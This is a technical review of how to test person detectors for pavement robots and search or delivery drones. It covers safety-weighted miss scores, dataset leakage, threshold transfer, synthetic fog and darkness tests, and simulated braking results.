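Rank 1 contains objects that will hit the vehicle before it can stop if both keep their speed and direction. Rank 2 contains objects that could hit it if they or the vehicle accelerated at up to 7.5 metres per second squared. Everything else is in rank 3. Of 27,973 labelled objects in street recordings, 952 were in rank 2 and none were in rank 1, so detection of the most dangerous objects could not be tested. For the three detectors tested, recall for rank 2 followed the same trend as ordinary recall as the threshold changed, and Bansal and colleagues report no change in the detectors' ranking. Larger input images improved ordinary recall more than recall for rank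 2, probably because they help mainly with distant objects.

Kaul and colleagues express each error as the braking it would require. For a stationary person at distance R, a machine with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

The score for a miss is the highest braking deceleration, a, that the machine needs while the miss lasts. If the pavement robot misses someone until they are 1.2 metres away, it needs to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, more than twice what its brakes can provide. The score for a false alarm is the average braking deceleration multiplied by the duration.

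Ranking two lidar systems by these scores instead of by their number of false tracks reversed their order. On the cars in nuScenes, the system with more false tracks (40,172 against 36,239) caused about a third less needless braking in total, because its false tracks required less braking on average. On another set of recordings, the same system caused more than twice as much needless braking as the other. Kaul and colleagues also found that about 90% of the missed cars with high braking scores in nuScenes were outside the recording vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth investigating, not to certify safety.

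A change in ranking doesn't by itself show which detector would cause fewer collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its score against the collision rate in a simulation where the car reacts to what it detects. Developers of pavement robots would need a similar check, because all these scores use limits and accelerations for cars.

### Scoring a search drone

For a search drone, a useful score is recall at a fixed number of false alarms per image. Suppose testers have 1,000 images containing 500 people and allow 0.1 false alarms per image. They lower the detector's confidence threshold until it has produced 100 false alarms. If it has found 430 people, its recall is 0.86. For an acceptance test, they should choose the threshold on tuning images and keep it fixed, as *AegisBench* (2026) recommends for any detector whose misses go unnoticed. The false alarm rate on new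 terrain will differ from 0.1, so they have to report it alongside recall.

Orkushpayev and colleagues instead recommend a threshold of about 0.2 as the best balance between precision and recall. Balance is a questionable aim in a search, because missing a casualty is usually far worse than taking a second look at a rock.

An operator has time for a limited number of second looks, and false alarms per image don't measure how much of that time is used. A drone that takes a picture every two seconds produces 1,800 images an hour and, at 0.1 per image, 180 false alarms. If each falsely detected rock causes an alarm in six overlapping images and the software groups those alarms, the operator receives 30 false alerts. An operator who watches three such drones receives 90 false alerts an hour, or one every 40 seconds, in addition to alerts for genuine detections. Alerts per operator-hour therefore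 depend on the detector, the flight plan, the grouping software and the number of drones.

AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a competition to find aircraft in drone video, makes the same distinction, with separate benchmarks for tracking and for detection in single images. An example in the *AOT Challenge Extended Abstract Template*, a form for entrants, highlights the best encounter detection rate among settings with fewer than 0.5 false alarms an hour.

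A search team doesn't need an exact box position, because an operator or a ground party will look around the spot. Li and colleagues found that their detector sometimes drew its box around the churned water beside a swimmer. With a required overlap of 0.5, the detector missed more than half of the people in the water. When they accepted any box within 100 pixels of the person, it missed fewer than 10% at every altitude. From 100 metres up, 100 pixels is about 4 metres, which is close enough for a rescue boat. But near a crowded beach, this looser rule could count a box around a wave as a detection of a nearby swimmer.

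Pyrrö, Naseri and Jung (2021), in *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection*, turned this idea into a set of matching rules:

- the required overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.0025;
- one box can match any number of people;
- a box must have at least a quarter of the area of the person's true box, so that a speck doesn't count (they left this rule out of their own experiments).

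The minimum overlap of 0.0025 follows from the size of the area that a ground team can search. People in the images are about 60 pixels wide, so a square box that contains one can be up to 60/√0.0025 = 1,200 pixels wide, or roughly 20 metres on the ground. If a detector draws one large box around five people, the result is scored as one false alarm and five misses under the usual rules, but as five hits under the rescue rules.

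Pyrrö and colleagues scored the same detector under both sets of rules, and then again after merging overlapping boxes.

| Matching rules | Boxes | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Separate | 90.1% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Rescue | Separate | 90.5% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| Rescue | Merged | 94.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% |

The new rules alone add less than two points of recall. Most of the gain comes with merging, which also allowed lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.05.

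Such loose rules are easy to exploit. Twelve boxes of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels cover a whole image of 4,000 by 3,000. A detector that always drew them would find every person of average size who didn't straddle a box edge, with about ten false alarms per image. So the rules are safe to use only with a limit on false alarms. Searchers may also need a smaller box in dense scrub, where 400 square metres takes a long time to search.

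### Scores for the acceptance criteria

The table gives suitable scores for each kind of machine. Each score needs a fixed threshold, an upper confidence bound and separate results for each condition class.

| Machine | Misses | False alarms | What counts as a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot | People not confirmed before the last safe braking point, per hazardous encounter; longest gap | Needless stops per hour, with those on road crossings counted separately | A position accurate enough to trigger the stop |
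| Delivery drone | Descents that continue towards a person, per descent with someone below; height at confirmation | Needlessly abandoned deliveries per 100 descents | Any box that makes the drone stop its descent |
| Search drone | Casualties never reported, per casualty flown over; recall at a fixed number of false alarms per image | Alerts per operator-hour | A box within an area that the ground team can search quickly |
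| Ground rescue robot | Casualties never reported, per casualty in view; rescuers not confirmed in time to stop, per hazardous encounter | Alerts per operator-hour; needless stops per hour | For casualties, a box that leads the operator to look in the right place; for rescuers, a position accurate enough to trigger the stop |

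## Tests on recorded images

Recorded images are the cheapest way to test a detector, and researchers have published many sets of them with a hand-drawn box around each person. But they built these sets to train and compare models, and most do not meet the needs of an acceptance test.

### The main test sets

*ForestPersons* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier drone image sets with a new one that imitates the view from a small drone flying beneath the trees. *HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses images from a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. *MOBDrone* (Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues, 2022) shows two divers playing people who have fallen overboard. *NOMAD* (Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang, 2023) shows 100 actors walking, lying down and hiding. At pavement level, JRDB was recorded from a robot on a university campus, while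 CityPersons and EuroCity Persons were recorded from cars.

| Set | Size | Viewpoint | Weather and light | Typical person, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | 1,647 images, 3,229 people | Drone at 40–65 m | Daylight, Mediterranean wilderness | 60 × 60 |
| SARD | 1,980 images, 6,525 people | Drone, slanting view | Daylight, one 35-minute video | Under 45 × 45 |
| WiSARD | About 45,000 images, 74,000 people | Drone, slanting view | Several seasons, day and night, colour and thermal | Wide range |
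| HIT-UAV | 2,898 thermal images, 12,312 people | Drone at 60–130 m | Day and night, no rain | Roughly 5–25 long |
| VisDrone | 10,209 still images, 148,000 people, plus video | Drone over towns and countryside | Varied weather and light | Wide range |
| MOBDrone | 126,170 images, 113,408 people | Drone at 10–60 m | One beach at different times of day | Half under 32 × 32 |
| NOMAD | 42,825 images, 100 actors | Drone at 10–90 m | Summer to winter, morning to evening | Wide range |
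| ForestPersons | 96,482 images, 204,078 people | Camera at 1.5–2 m | Clear, light rain or snow cover; no night | Wide range |
| JRDB | 64 minutes of video | Pavement robot | Indoors and outdoors | Wide range |
| CityPersons | 5,000 images | Car | Dry, daytime | At least 50 high in the usual scoring |
| EuroCity Persons | About 47,000 images | Car | Dry and wet, day and night | At least 40 high in the usual scoring |

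The people counts are numbers of labelled boxes, so the same person can be counted many times. The sizes refer to the original image, and the HIT-UAV size is an estimate based on the lens and flying height. A HERIDAL image is about 4,000 pixels wide, so shrinking it to 640 pixels wide leaves a 60-pixel person less than 10 pixels across.

The name of an image set doesn't establish exactly which images it contains. Pyrrö and colleagues count 1,647 images in HERIDAL, Russell Bernal and colleagues mention about 500, and *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) lists 68,000, presumably because it counts small patches cut from the images. A report that a detector "passed on HERIDAL" therefore needs to list the test files, ideally with a checksum for each.

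A large number of images can also come from a small number of scenes. All the SARD images come from one 35-minute video, according to *A lightweight and accurate YOLO-like network for small target detection* (2022). MOBDrone keeps 30 images for every second of video from a single beach. In tests by Cafarelli and colleagues, their best detector's average precision fell from 0.97 at 10 metres, measured on a single clip, to 0.21 at 60 metres. But it rose from 0.40 at 30 metres to 0.54 at 40, so differences between the clips must have outweighed the extra height.

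Kim and colleagues measured how much new scenes matter for training a standard detector. Its average precision was 65.3% with all their training images, 60.8% with a tenth of the images from every video, and 53.5% with only a tenth of the videos.

### Shared scenes and duplicate images

Two images taken a couple of seconds apart usually show the same people against the same background. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector's score is inflated because it has practically learned the scene. The HIT-UAV dataset is open to this problem because Suo and colleagues kept one image for about every two seconds of video, then divided the images into 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for tuning.

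In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (November 2026), Venkat and Anjali noticed that the HIT-UAV image numbers form 39 unbroken blocks, each with one altitude and one light condition. They treated each block as a separate recording and found that all 39 had images on both sides of the published split. Both work for Numberz.ai, which funded the study.

They then divided the blocks into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the others. Their own small detector has 46,000 parameters and examines only spots that stand out from their surroundings. With a threshold intended to give 0.1 false alarms per image, it found 32.7% of people on the published split and 12.3% when whole blocks were held out. When the same network searched the entire image, it found 25.2% on the published split and 6.5% with whole blocks held out.

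Venkat and Anjali call this comparison exploratory. They had no flight logs to confirm that the blocks were separate recordings, and they chose some settings using images from blocks that later served as test data. The two procedures also differ in more than the shared scenes. However, choosing settings on test images should make the held-out result look better, as should the higher false alarm rate in that test (0.18 per image, against 0.11). The gap might well be larger in a cleaner comparison.

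In a repeat of the held-out test, with settings chosen only from training and tuning blocks, the small detector's recall was 10.4%. The standard detector YOLO11n had a recall of 54.5%, with 0.14 false alarms per image. Suo and colleagues' results for a different standard detector on the published split imply a recall of at least 84%. That detector also produced more false alarms, about 0.6 per image, so shared scenes explain only part of the difference in recall.

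In the release of the HERIDAL dataset that Venkat and Anjali downloaded, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Some location codes found only in the test set referred to training locations that also had another code. If people were spread evenly over the images, a detector that found everyone in the copied images and 70% of the people in the rest would find 89% of people overall.

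The release is a modified version, and Venkat and Anjali make no claim about other versions. They don't show that the duplicates affected the results of Pyrrö and colleagues, who used 101 test images. The duplicates changed Venkat and Anjali's own results by less than one percentage point, because they had already held out whole locations.

Splitting a dataset by video is better than splitting it by image, but it still doesn't test a detector in a new place. Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, held out five MOBDrone videos containing 835 labelled people. On the original images, their best detector found only 38% of them, even though the test videos come from the same beach as the training videos. ForestPersons is also split by video, so two videos of the same part of a forest could end up on different sides of the split.

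### Thresholds and scores at new locations

After removing duplicates and merging locations that had two names, Venkat and Anjali had 1,582 HERIDAL images with 3,091 people at 15 locations. They trained detectors on some locations, used another to set the threshold, and kept that threshold when testing on the rest. The false alarm rate was well above the intended rate in every run.

| Detector | Intended false alarms per image | Actual | Recall |
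|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, main run | 0.5 | 0.87 | 45.1% |
| YOLO11n, main run | 1.0 | 1.68 | 53.1% |
| YOLO11n, earlier run | 0.5 | 1.70 | 52.6% |
| YOLO11n, earlier run | 1.0 | 3.08 | 59.0% |
| Small detector | 0.5 | 2.24 | 50.9% |
| Small detector | 1.0 | 3.61 | 59.8% |

YOLO11n produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. The two runs used the same training recipe but different computers and software versions, so retraining alone can change how well a detector's threshold transfers. An assessor must therefore test the exact network that will go into the machine.

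The extra false alarms also make recall look better. When the researchers adjusted the threshold on the test images to get exactly 0.5 false alarms per image, YOLO11n's recall was 36.9%. A drone at a new location has no labelled images for that adjustment.

A second model on the ground rescored small crops that the drone sent from around YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring points in each image. Recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 12.5. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image, but that change could easily be due to chance. The researchers planned this comparison of gains only after the run, and about half of the gain in recall came from one location, which contains 1,312 of the 3,091 people. At two images a second, 0.64 false alarms per image is 77 a minute, although many would be repeated detections of the same object, such as a rock.

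A detector's average precision on one set of images is also a poor guide to its average precision on another. Kim and colleagues trained the same type of detector on six image sets, then tested each version on the test images from its own set and on test images of their own.

| Training set | Average precision on its own test images | On ForestPersons |
|---|---|---|
| SARD | 90.8% | 7.8% |
| COCO, everyday photographs | 82.5% | 66.9% |
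| CrowdHuman, crowded scenes | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| HERIDAL | 70.8% | 0.3% |
| CityPersons | 62.5% | 15.1% |
| WiSARD | 51.7% | 29.0% |

The detector with the best score on its own images ranked fifth on the new ones. The change from a drone's view to a ground-level view explains much of the drop in score for HERIDAL and SARD, but not for CityPersons, whose images were also taken near the ground. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) also reports that a detector with a high score on HERIDAL failed on drone images from an actual search.

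A change of season alone can sharply reduce a detector's average precision. A YOLOv11 detector that Kim and colleagues trained only on winter images had an average precision of 66.9% in winter, 6.3% in summer and 1.6% in autumn. The same kind of detector trained on summer images fell from 65.4% in summer to 21.6% in winter, although they describe models trained in summer as relatively stable. Training on all seasons brought every figure to at least 65%.

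### Footage of a walker and a motionless person

Venkat and Anjali also filmed people at a site that no detector had trained on. A person in red walked along a bright gravel trail, and the researchers counted how often that person was among a detector's 16 highest-scoring points. This measure is generous because a detector with a fixed threshold might not report all 16.

| Height | Images | Small detector | YOLO11n, image shrunk to 640 pixels | YOLO11n, shrunk to 1,280 | YOLO11n, 24 full-size tiles |
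|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 m | 109 | 74% | 2% | 89% | 92% |
| 89 m | 8 | 50% | 38% | 50% | 88% |
| 60 m | 26 | 40% | 23% | 46% | 50% |
| 9 m | 52 | 92% | 69% | 17% | 4% |

Dividing the image into tiles worked best at 117 metres and almost completely failed at 9. It takes 24 passes of the network per image, which may be too many for a drone's computer. A delivery drone passes through these heights as it descends, so its acceptance test needs separate results for each height, measured with the image size and settings the drone will use.

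The results for a motionless person were much worse. One person in ordinary earth-coloured clothes lay in the open with the drone at 117 metres, sat by a tree with it at 90 metres, and sat or lay half under the canopy with it at 60 metres. The small detector had this person among its 16 candidates in 0 to 1% of images, and the best YOLO11n setting in 0 to 7.5%. When the person wore a bright vest, YOLO11n reached up to 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but 33% or less at 117 metres.

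The three earth-tone clips contain only 51, 44 and 64 images of one person at one site. Height, pose, clothing and cover all changed between the clips, so nobody can tell which caused the misses. The vest makes colour a likely factor. Search drones have to find casualties who wear dull clothing and can't move, and a good HERIDAL score is little evidence that a detector will find them.

### Rules for an acceptance set

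The first requirement is to keep every image of the test locations out of training and threshold setting. An assessor should define a location by where the camera was, not by the name of a folder. Checksums will reveal exact copies. Finding near-copies requires a program that compares image content, and somebody should look at the closest matches. The people and clothes in the test images should also be new, since a detector may have learned to recognize the coat of an actor who appears at every site.

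The developer fixes the threshold, the image size and the confirmation rule before the test. The assessor reports both recall and the actual false alarm rate, and fails the detector if either misses its limit. For example, if YOLO11n had to stay below 0.5 false alarms per image, it would fail on the main run in Venkat and Anjali's study, where it produced 0.87 per image, regardless of its recall.

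Intervals must reflect the number of locations. Venkat and Anjali use a bootstrap, which treats the tested locations as a stand-in for all similar places:

1. Draw 15 locations at random from the 15 tested, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate recall for all the people in that draw.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

YOLO11n's recall is 45.1%, with an interval of 38.0% to 61.0% once location is taken into account. Treating the 3,091 people as independent would narrow the interval to about 43.3% to 46.9%. A sample of roughly 70 independent people would give an interval about as wide as the first.

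A bootstrap over 15 locations is rough, especially when one location holds 42% of the people, and it can't represent terrain that nobody filmed. The assessor should therefore also set a pass mark for each location. If a detector passes at all 15, it could still fail at up to 18% of similar locations, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 5% requires passing at 59 locations without a failure.

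Finally, the developer must not have access to the set. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 90%, and the assessor scores each on the same 500 people. If chance affects each version independently, the best one will score about 92.5%, although none is better than the others. Someone other than the developer should hold the images, allow one attempt per set and withhold pictures of the misses until the decision is final. Public sets can't meet this condition because developers can download them.

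### Overlap with web images used in pretraining

Most detectors start from a network already trained on web images. For older detectors, those images usually come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs published in 2014. COCO predates HERIDAL and the later drone sets in the table, so overlap with them is not a concern.

It is harder to check whether newer models were trained on the test images. Some detectors can look for any object that a user describes in words because they learned from very large collections of web images and captions, and developers often don't publish a full list of those images. HERIDAL and VisDrone have been online for years, so these collections could easily include copies of their images or figures from research papers that show them. An image without its bounding boxes should teach a detector less than a labelled one, but how much it would raise a test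 score is unknown.

Kim and colleagues tested several models on ForestPersons, an image set they presented in March 2026, after the models' release. The best, Grounding DINO, had an average precision of 77.8% without any training on the set, against 92.7% for a standard detector trained on it. The images were probably not yet public when Grounding DINO was trained, so overlap with its training data is unlikely to explain its score. General-purpose chat models were far worse at drawing boxes, with GPT-5 scoring 0.7%.

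For an acceptance test, the safest approach is to record new images after the developer has frozen the model. The assessor should also ask for a list of everything used in training, including the source of any downloaded model. A developer who started from a model that someone else had adapted to drone images may not know that it was trained on VisDrone's test images.

### Partly hidden people and crowds

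Tests on both image sets with detailed visibility labels confirm that detectors miss people more often when more of the body is hidden. Russell Bernal and colleagues calculate visibility by adding a fixed percentage for each visible body part, and sort the results into ten levels. They tested three detectors, trained on everyday photographs, at five distances. Scores dropped sharply as more of the body was hidden, even at 10 metres, and as distance increased, even when the whole body was visible. Detectors trained on aerial images would probably do better.

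All ten detectors that Kim and colleagues trained on the ForestPersons dataset did better on people who were more visible, whether they were standing, sitting or lying. The test split is large, with 20,867 labelled people, but hidden people are hard to label as well as to detect. Six other annotators redrew the boxes on 241 of the images, containing 525 labelled people. Each annotator matched 84% to 93% of the original boxes, and some mismatches were people the annotator had missed. They agreed on the level of visibility in only about 62% of cases.

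Labelling errors limit how low a miss rate any test can support, and here they are most likely in the class where detectors miss the most people. Staged recordings can avoid these errors because the organisers know where everyone is. HIT-UAV has a related weakness, since its annotators could mark unclear objects as "DontCare". If scoring ignores those areas, any people in them are not counted.

The evidence on crowds is less direct. In the comparison of training sets, the detector trained on CrowdHuman scored 74.8% on its own crowded images, while the one trained on COCO scored 82.5% on everyday photographs. The different training images may explain some of the gap. Neither figure shows whether the missed people stood at the edge of the crowd nearest the camera, where a pavement robot would meet them first. An acceptance test should report separate results for people at that edge and for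 people whose boxes overlap a neighbour's.

### People lying down or crouching

Detectors perform worse on unusual poses in large part because of their training images. Kim and colleagues trained each detector twice, once on standing people only and once on people in all poses. The table gives the average precision of two of these detectors over the stricter range of overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

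| Detector and training | Standing | Sitting | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, standing only | 60.1% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| YOLOv11, all poses | 65.5% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, standing only | 58.0% | 47.0% | 42.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, all poses | 63.1% | 66.1% | 61.0% |

With suitable training, both detectors found lying people almost as well as standing ones. The near-total failure to find a motionless person in the footage by Venkat and Anjali doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the ForestPersons camera was at most two metres above the ground. A lying body therefore filled many more pixels than it would from a drone at 117 metres, and the good results may not hold at that height.

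ForestPersons has no separate class for crouching, and its annotators gave the nearest label to people who were changing position. Tests of pavement robots need a crouching class, because a person who crouches to tie a shoe may go undetected in image after image.

### Children, wheelchair users and skin tone

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier research in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. The paper itself analyzes eight detectors on street images from EuroCity Persons. It compares miss rates by leg and elbow position, the direction the body faces and which joints are hidden, and examines whether differences remain when the bounding boxes have the same height.

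A child's bounding box is shorter than an adult's at the same distance, so a detector could miss children only because it misses small boxes. Testers can check whether size explains the misses by comparing children with more distant adults of the same height in pixels. The miss rate for children at each distance matters more for the acceptance decision, though, because a robot has to stop for a small child regardless of why its detector might miss one.

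Search datasets provide little evidence about detecting children. All of NOMAD's actors were at least 18, and MOBDrone's two people in distress were professional divers. Russell Bernal and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women, aged up to 78 and from varied ethnic backgrounds, but did not break down their results by sex, age or ethnic background, although the varied sample makes this possible.

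Some of the available evidence on skin tone and sex concerns faces rather than whole bodies. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reviews earlier tests of face detectors. One found that the detectors detected women more often than men, another found the opposite, and all the tests that compared skin tones found more misses for dark-skinned people. The size of the effect could be quite different for a pavement robot, which often meets people from behind or in winter clothes. Thermal images show people as bright shapes without visible skin colour, which should remove this cause of misses, though clothing can still hide body heat.

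Such comparisons need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 10% and 12%, a test needs about 3,800 independent people in each group. *WIDER-FAIR* divides its images into eight groups by ethnicity and sex. The smallest group has 609 images, and one ethnic group makes up 71% of the set. A finding of "no significant difference" between small groups may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one.

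Wheelchair users are an even smaller group. NOMAD's actors all walked, and the pose labels in ForestPersons don't distinguish someone in a wheelchair from someone sitting on a log. If 1 in 500 people on a pavement uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 20,000 people contains only about 40 wheelchair users, too few to show that a detector misses fewer than 7% of them. Testers must seek out wheelchair users, as they must seek out encounters in snow, and include different types of chair and enough places.

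### What recorded images cannot show

Recorded images don't change in response to the detector's output. A robot that slows down after its first detection takes more images of the person near the point where it began braking. In a recording, the camera moves as it did on the day, even if the new detector would have stopped the robot three seconds earlier. Stored images also arrive on time and in order, whereas a computer on a hot drone may skip some images. Testers can't use single photographs, such as those in HERIDAL, to check a confirmation rule or measure the longest gap between detections.

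Many image sets contain too little empty ground to measure false alarms. Every HERIDAL image in the count by Pyrrö and colleagues contains at least one person, while a search drone spends most of its flight over places with nobody there. Kim and colleagues collected 193 images of summer forest without people, and their detector produced 13 false alarms on them. At one image every two seconds, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. About 28% of MOBDrone's images show only water, so it is more useful for measuring false alarms, at least over one stretch of sea.

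The number of images of each condition in a test set doesn't show how often that condition occurs in use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of seasons, places and weather in ForestPersons reflects how they collected it. A rescue service can weight the miss rate for each season by that season's share of its own past searches, provided that the set contains enough people from every season to measure each rate.

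## Tests on altered and simulated images

Recorded image sets rarely contain enough fog, smoke or darkness to test a detector in each condition. Testers can add these conditions to clear photographs or build whole scenes in a simulator. Both methods produce thousands of cases cheaply, and testers know exactly where every person is. But a computed image contains only the effects programmed into it, so a detector's misses in these images may not match its misses outdoors.

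### Adding fog, rain, blur and darkness

Haze blocks part of the light from a scene and scatters other light into the lens. The standard formula has one term for each effect:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

J is a pixel's brightness in the clear image, A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that gets through. Suppose a jacket has a brightness of 0.30, the ground behind it 0.50 and the haze 0.70. With a transmission of 0.25, the jacket becomes 0.60 and the ground 0.65. The difference between them shrinks to a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.05.

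Transmission falls with distance d, at a rate set by the density of the haze, β:

t = e^(−β × d)

Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images with added fog, uses fog densities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. In the densest fog, a pavement robot's image of someone 4.5 metres away keeps 91% of the contrast, while a search drone's image from 117 metres keeps 10%. The same fog test may therefore be severe for a drone but trivial for a robot.

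The formula does not account for noise, which a real camera adds after fog has weakened the contrast. A program that adds fog to a finished photograph weakens the noise along with the contrast, so the altered image can be easier for a detector than one taken in real fog of the same density.

Darkening takes more steps, because image files store brightness on a curved scale. The program converts the stored values to amounts of light, multiplies them by the share of light that remains, adds noise and converts them back. Photographers measure lost light in stops. Each stop halves the light, so a loss of 4.5 stops leaves about 1/22 of it. For motion blur, the program averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line. For rain, it blurs and darkens the image slightly, then draws streaks in one direction.

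### From ImageNet-C to object detection

Hendrycks and Dietterich made such tests popular in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 changes at five severities to photographs of single objects. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same changes to three detection datasets and divided a detector's average score over all 75 combinations of change and severity by its score on the clean images. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its score on one set of everyday photographs, 50% on another, and 33% on street scenes, which contain many small objects.

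Michaelis and colleagues asked developers not to train on any of the 15 image changes, because the test is meant to measure how a detector performs on changes it wasn't trained on. An acceptance test needs the same rule and separate results for each change.

### The AegisBench tests on search images

*AegisBench*, a 2026 preprint, applies this approach to search drones. It alters images in nine ways, each at three severities: glare from water, muddy water, standing water, smoke, firelit haze, dust, rain, motion blur and low light. With the clean images, that makes 28 versions of each test set. It tests three detectors of different designs (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on every version of HERIDAL and SARD, giving 168 conditions.

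The researchers chose each detector's threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as a search team would have to in flight. The table gives recall at the highest severity, from the worst of the three detectors to the best.

| Change | HERIDAL (337 people) | SARD (1,097 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Water glare | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Standing water | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
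| Firelit haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light (4.5 stops) | 0% | 0% |

Rain and motion blur reduced recall far more on HERIDAL than on SARD, probably because the program makes rain streaks and blur longer in larger images. At the highest severity, the blur is 100 pixels long in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD, although most people in both sets are roughly 32 to 96 pixels across. *AegisBench* therefore doesn't show that rain is worse for high-flying drones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a similar test for programs that count people in crowds, avoids this problem by scaling its changes to the spacing between heads.

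Glare did the most harm by causing false alarms. On SARD, it raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%. Glare would look like one of the milder conditions in a report that gave only recall.

Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the images almost equally, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in SARD's smoky images and 6% in the dusty ones. So testers can't predict recall from a simple measure such as contrast.

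### Recall in low light

At a loss of 4.5 stops, no detector found anyone in either set. Lowering the thresholds would hardly have helped, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, was at most 1%. Two more YOLOv11 detectors, trained from different random starting points, also found nobody. The preprint gives an interval of 0% to 0% for these results, but it comes from resampling the images, which always gives 0% when there are no detections. If the results for SARD's 1,097 people were independent, the exact binomial bound would still allow a recall of up to 0.3%.

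The detectors' results differed more when the loss of light was smaller. With 1.6 stops less light, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. The images evidently still contained information that YOLOv11 and RT-DETR failed to use.

It is less clear how much information remains at 4.5 stops. Under the published settings, a mid-grey pixel drops from 0.22 to 0.01 on a scale of light from 0 to 1. The program then adds constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.028, almost three times the remaining signal. At 1.6 stops, the signal is about seven times the noise. The assumed noise may therefore have contributed as much as the darkness to the complete failure, and a better sensor might improve the result. The researchers list the separate effects of brightness, noise and colour as an open question.

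They also ran their SARD-trained YOLOv11 detector on real night images, using the 300 darkest test images from VisDrone after checking by eye that each showed dusk or night. It found 2 of 759 people. This agrees with the synthetic result, but the test had no daytime control. VisDrone shows lit city streets and SARD shows open country, so the detector might have missed most of these people in daylight too. Running it on daytime images of the same streets would show whether darkness caused the misses.

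Even when recall fell sharply, the boxes that the detectors still drew mostly stayed in place. On SARD, YOLOv11's remaining boxes overlapped its boxes on the clean images by at least 0.78 on average. An operator would therefore see few misplaced boxes to warn of a problem. If the detector missed everyone in view, the screen would show no boxes, just as it would if nobody were there.

### Training on darkened images

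The researchers then gave each detector extra training on SARD images darkened by 1.6 or 2.9 stops, and retested it on images darkened by 4.5 stops. Recall rose from zero to 19% for YOLOv11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR. Across the 24 altered conditions other than low light, the extra training improved Faster R-CNN by an average of 4 percentage points, but worsened YOLOv11 by 2 and RT-DETR by 4.

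On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people, up from 2 before retraining. A buyer who saw only the synthetic scores would have concluded that the developer had made real progress on night searches. Once a developer has trained a detector on images darkened by a particular method, a test that uses the same method is weak evidence of how the detector performs in real darkness.

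*AegisBench* has other limits. It applies one change at a time, although a night flood combines darkness, rain and glare. It covers two image sets, and the repeated training runs used only SARD. Its severity levels increase in a stated physical or image measure, except for rain, where they follow the program's settings. The levels were not fitted to measurements from real disasters. *CrowdCC* measures two statistics of image appearance for rain and two for snow, and requires its synthetic weather to fall within the range typical of real weather images, but it does not claim that detectors would rank the same way in real weather.

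### Simulated pedestrians in front of a braking car

Simulated images, unlike recorded ones, reflect the machine's braking, because the simulator draws each new image from the machine's current position. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. The system's pedestrian detector was a small version of YOLOv5 trained on everyday photographs.

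| What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable for adults and children |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 for each of four combinations, with an adult and with a child | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 with an adult, 15 with a child | Adults mostly found, but at least one late stop; children unreliable |
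| Fog, at 50% of the simulator's scale | 5 with an adult, 5 with a child | Adults sometimes found late; children consistently missed |

In another experiment, the researchers kept the weather and clothing the same and changed only the pedestrian's size. The detector's confidence scores for children were consistently too low to trigger the brakes, while its results for adults were fairly stable.

A few runs are enough to expose a failure this common. If runs are independent, five misses in five runs rule out a miss rate below 55% with 95% confidence. Five runs without a miss would be much less informative, since they are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

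The researchers then tried several repairs. They trained the detector on an extra 1,000 images of children made with the same simulator, which cut collisions in the failed scenes from 100% to zero in clear weather. The car also braked successfully in fog. But the detector may have learned only what children look like in CARLA, so the result doesn't show that it would find real children more often. Separately, the researchers left the detector unchanged and made the car brake gently at 30% detection confidence and fully above 85%. The car still hit a child in 2 of 25 runs, which gives an upper confidence bound of 23% on the collision rate.

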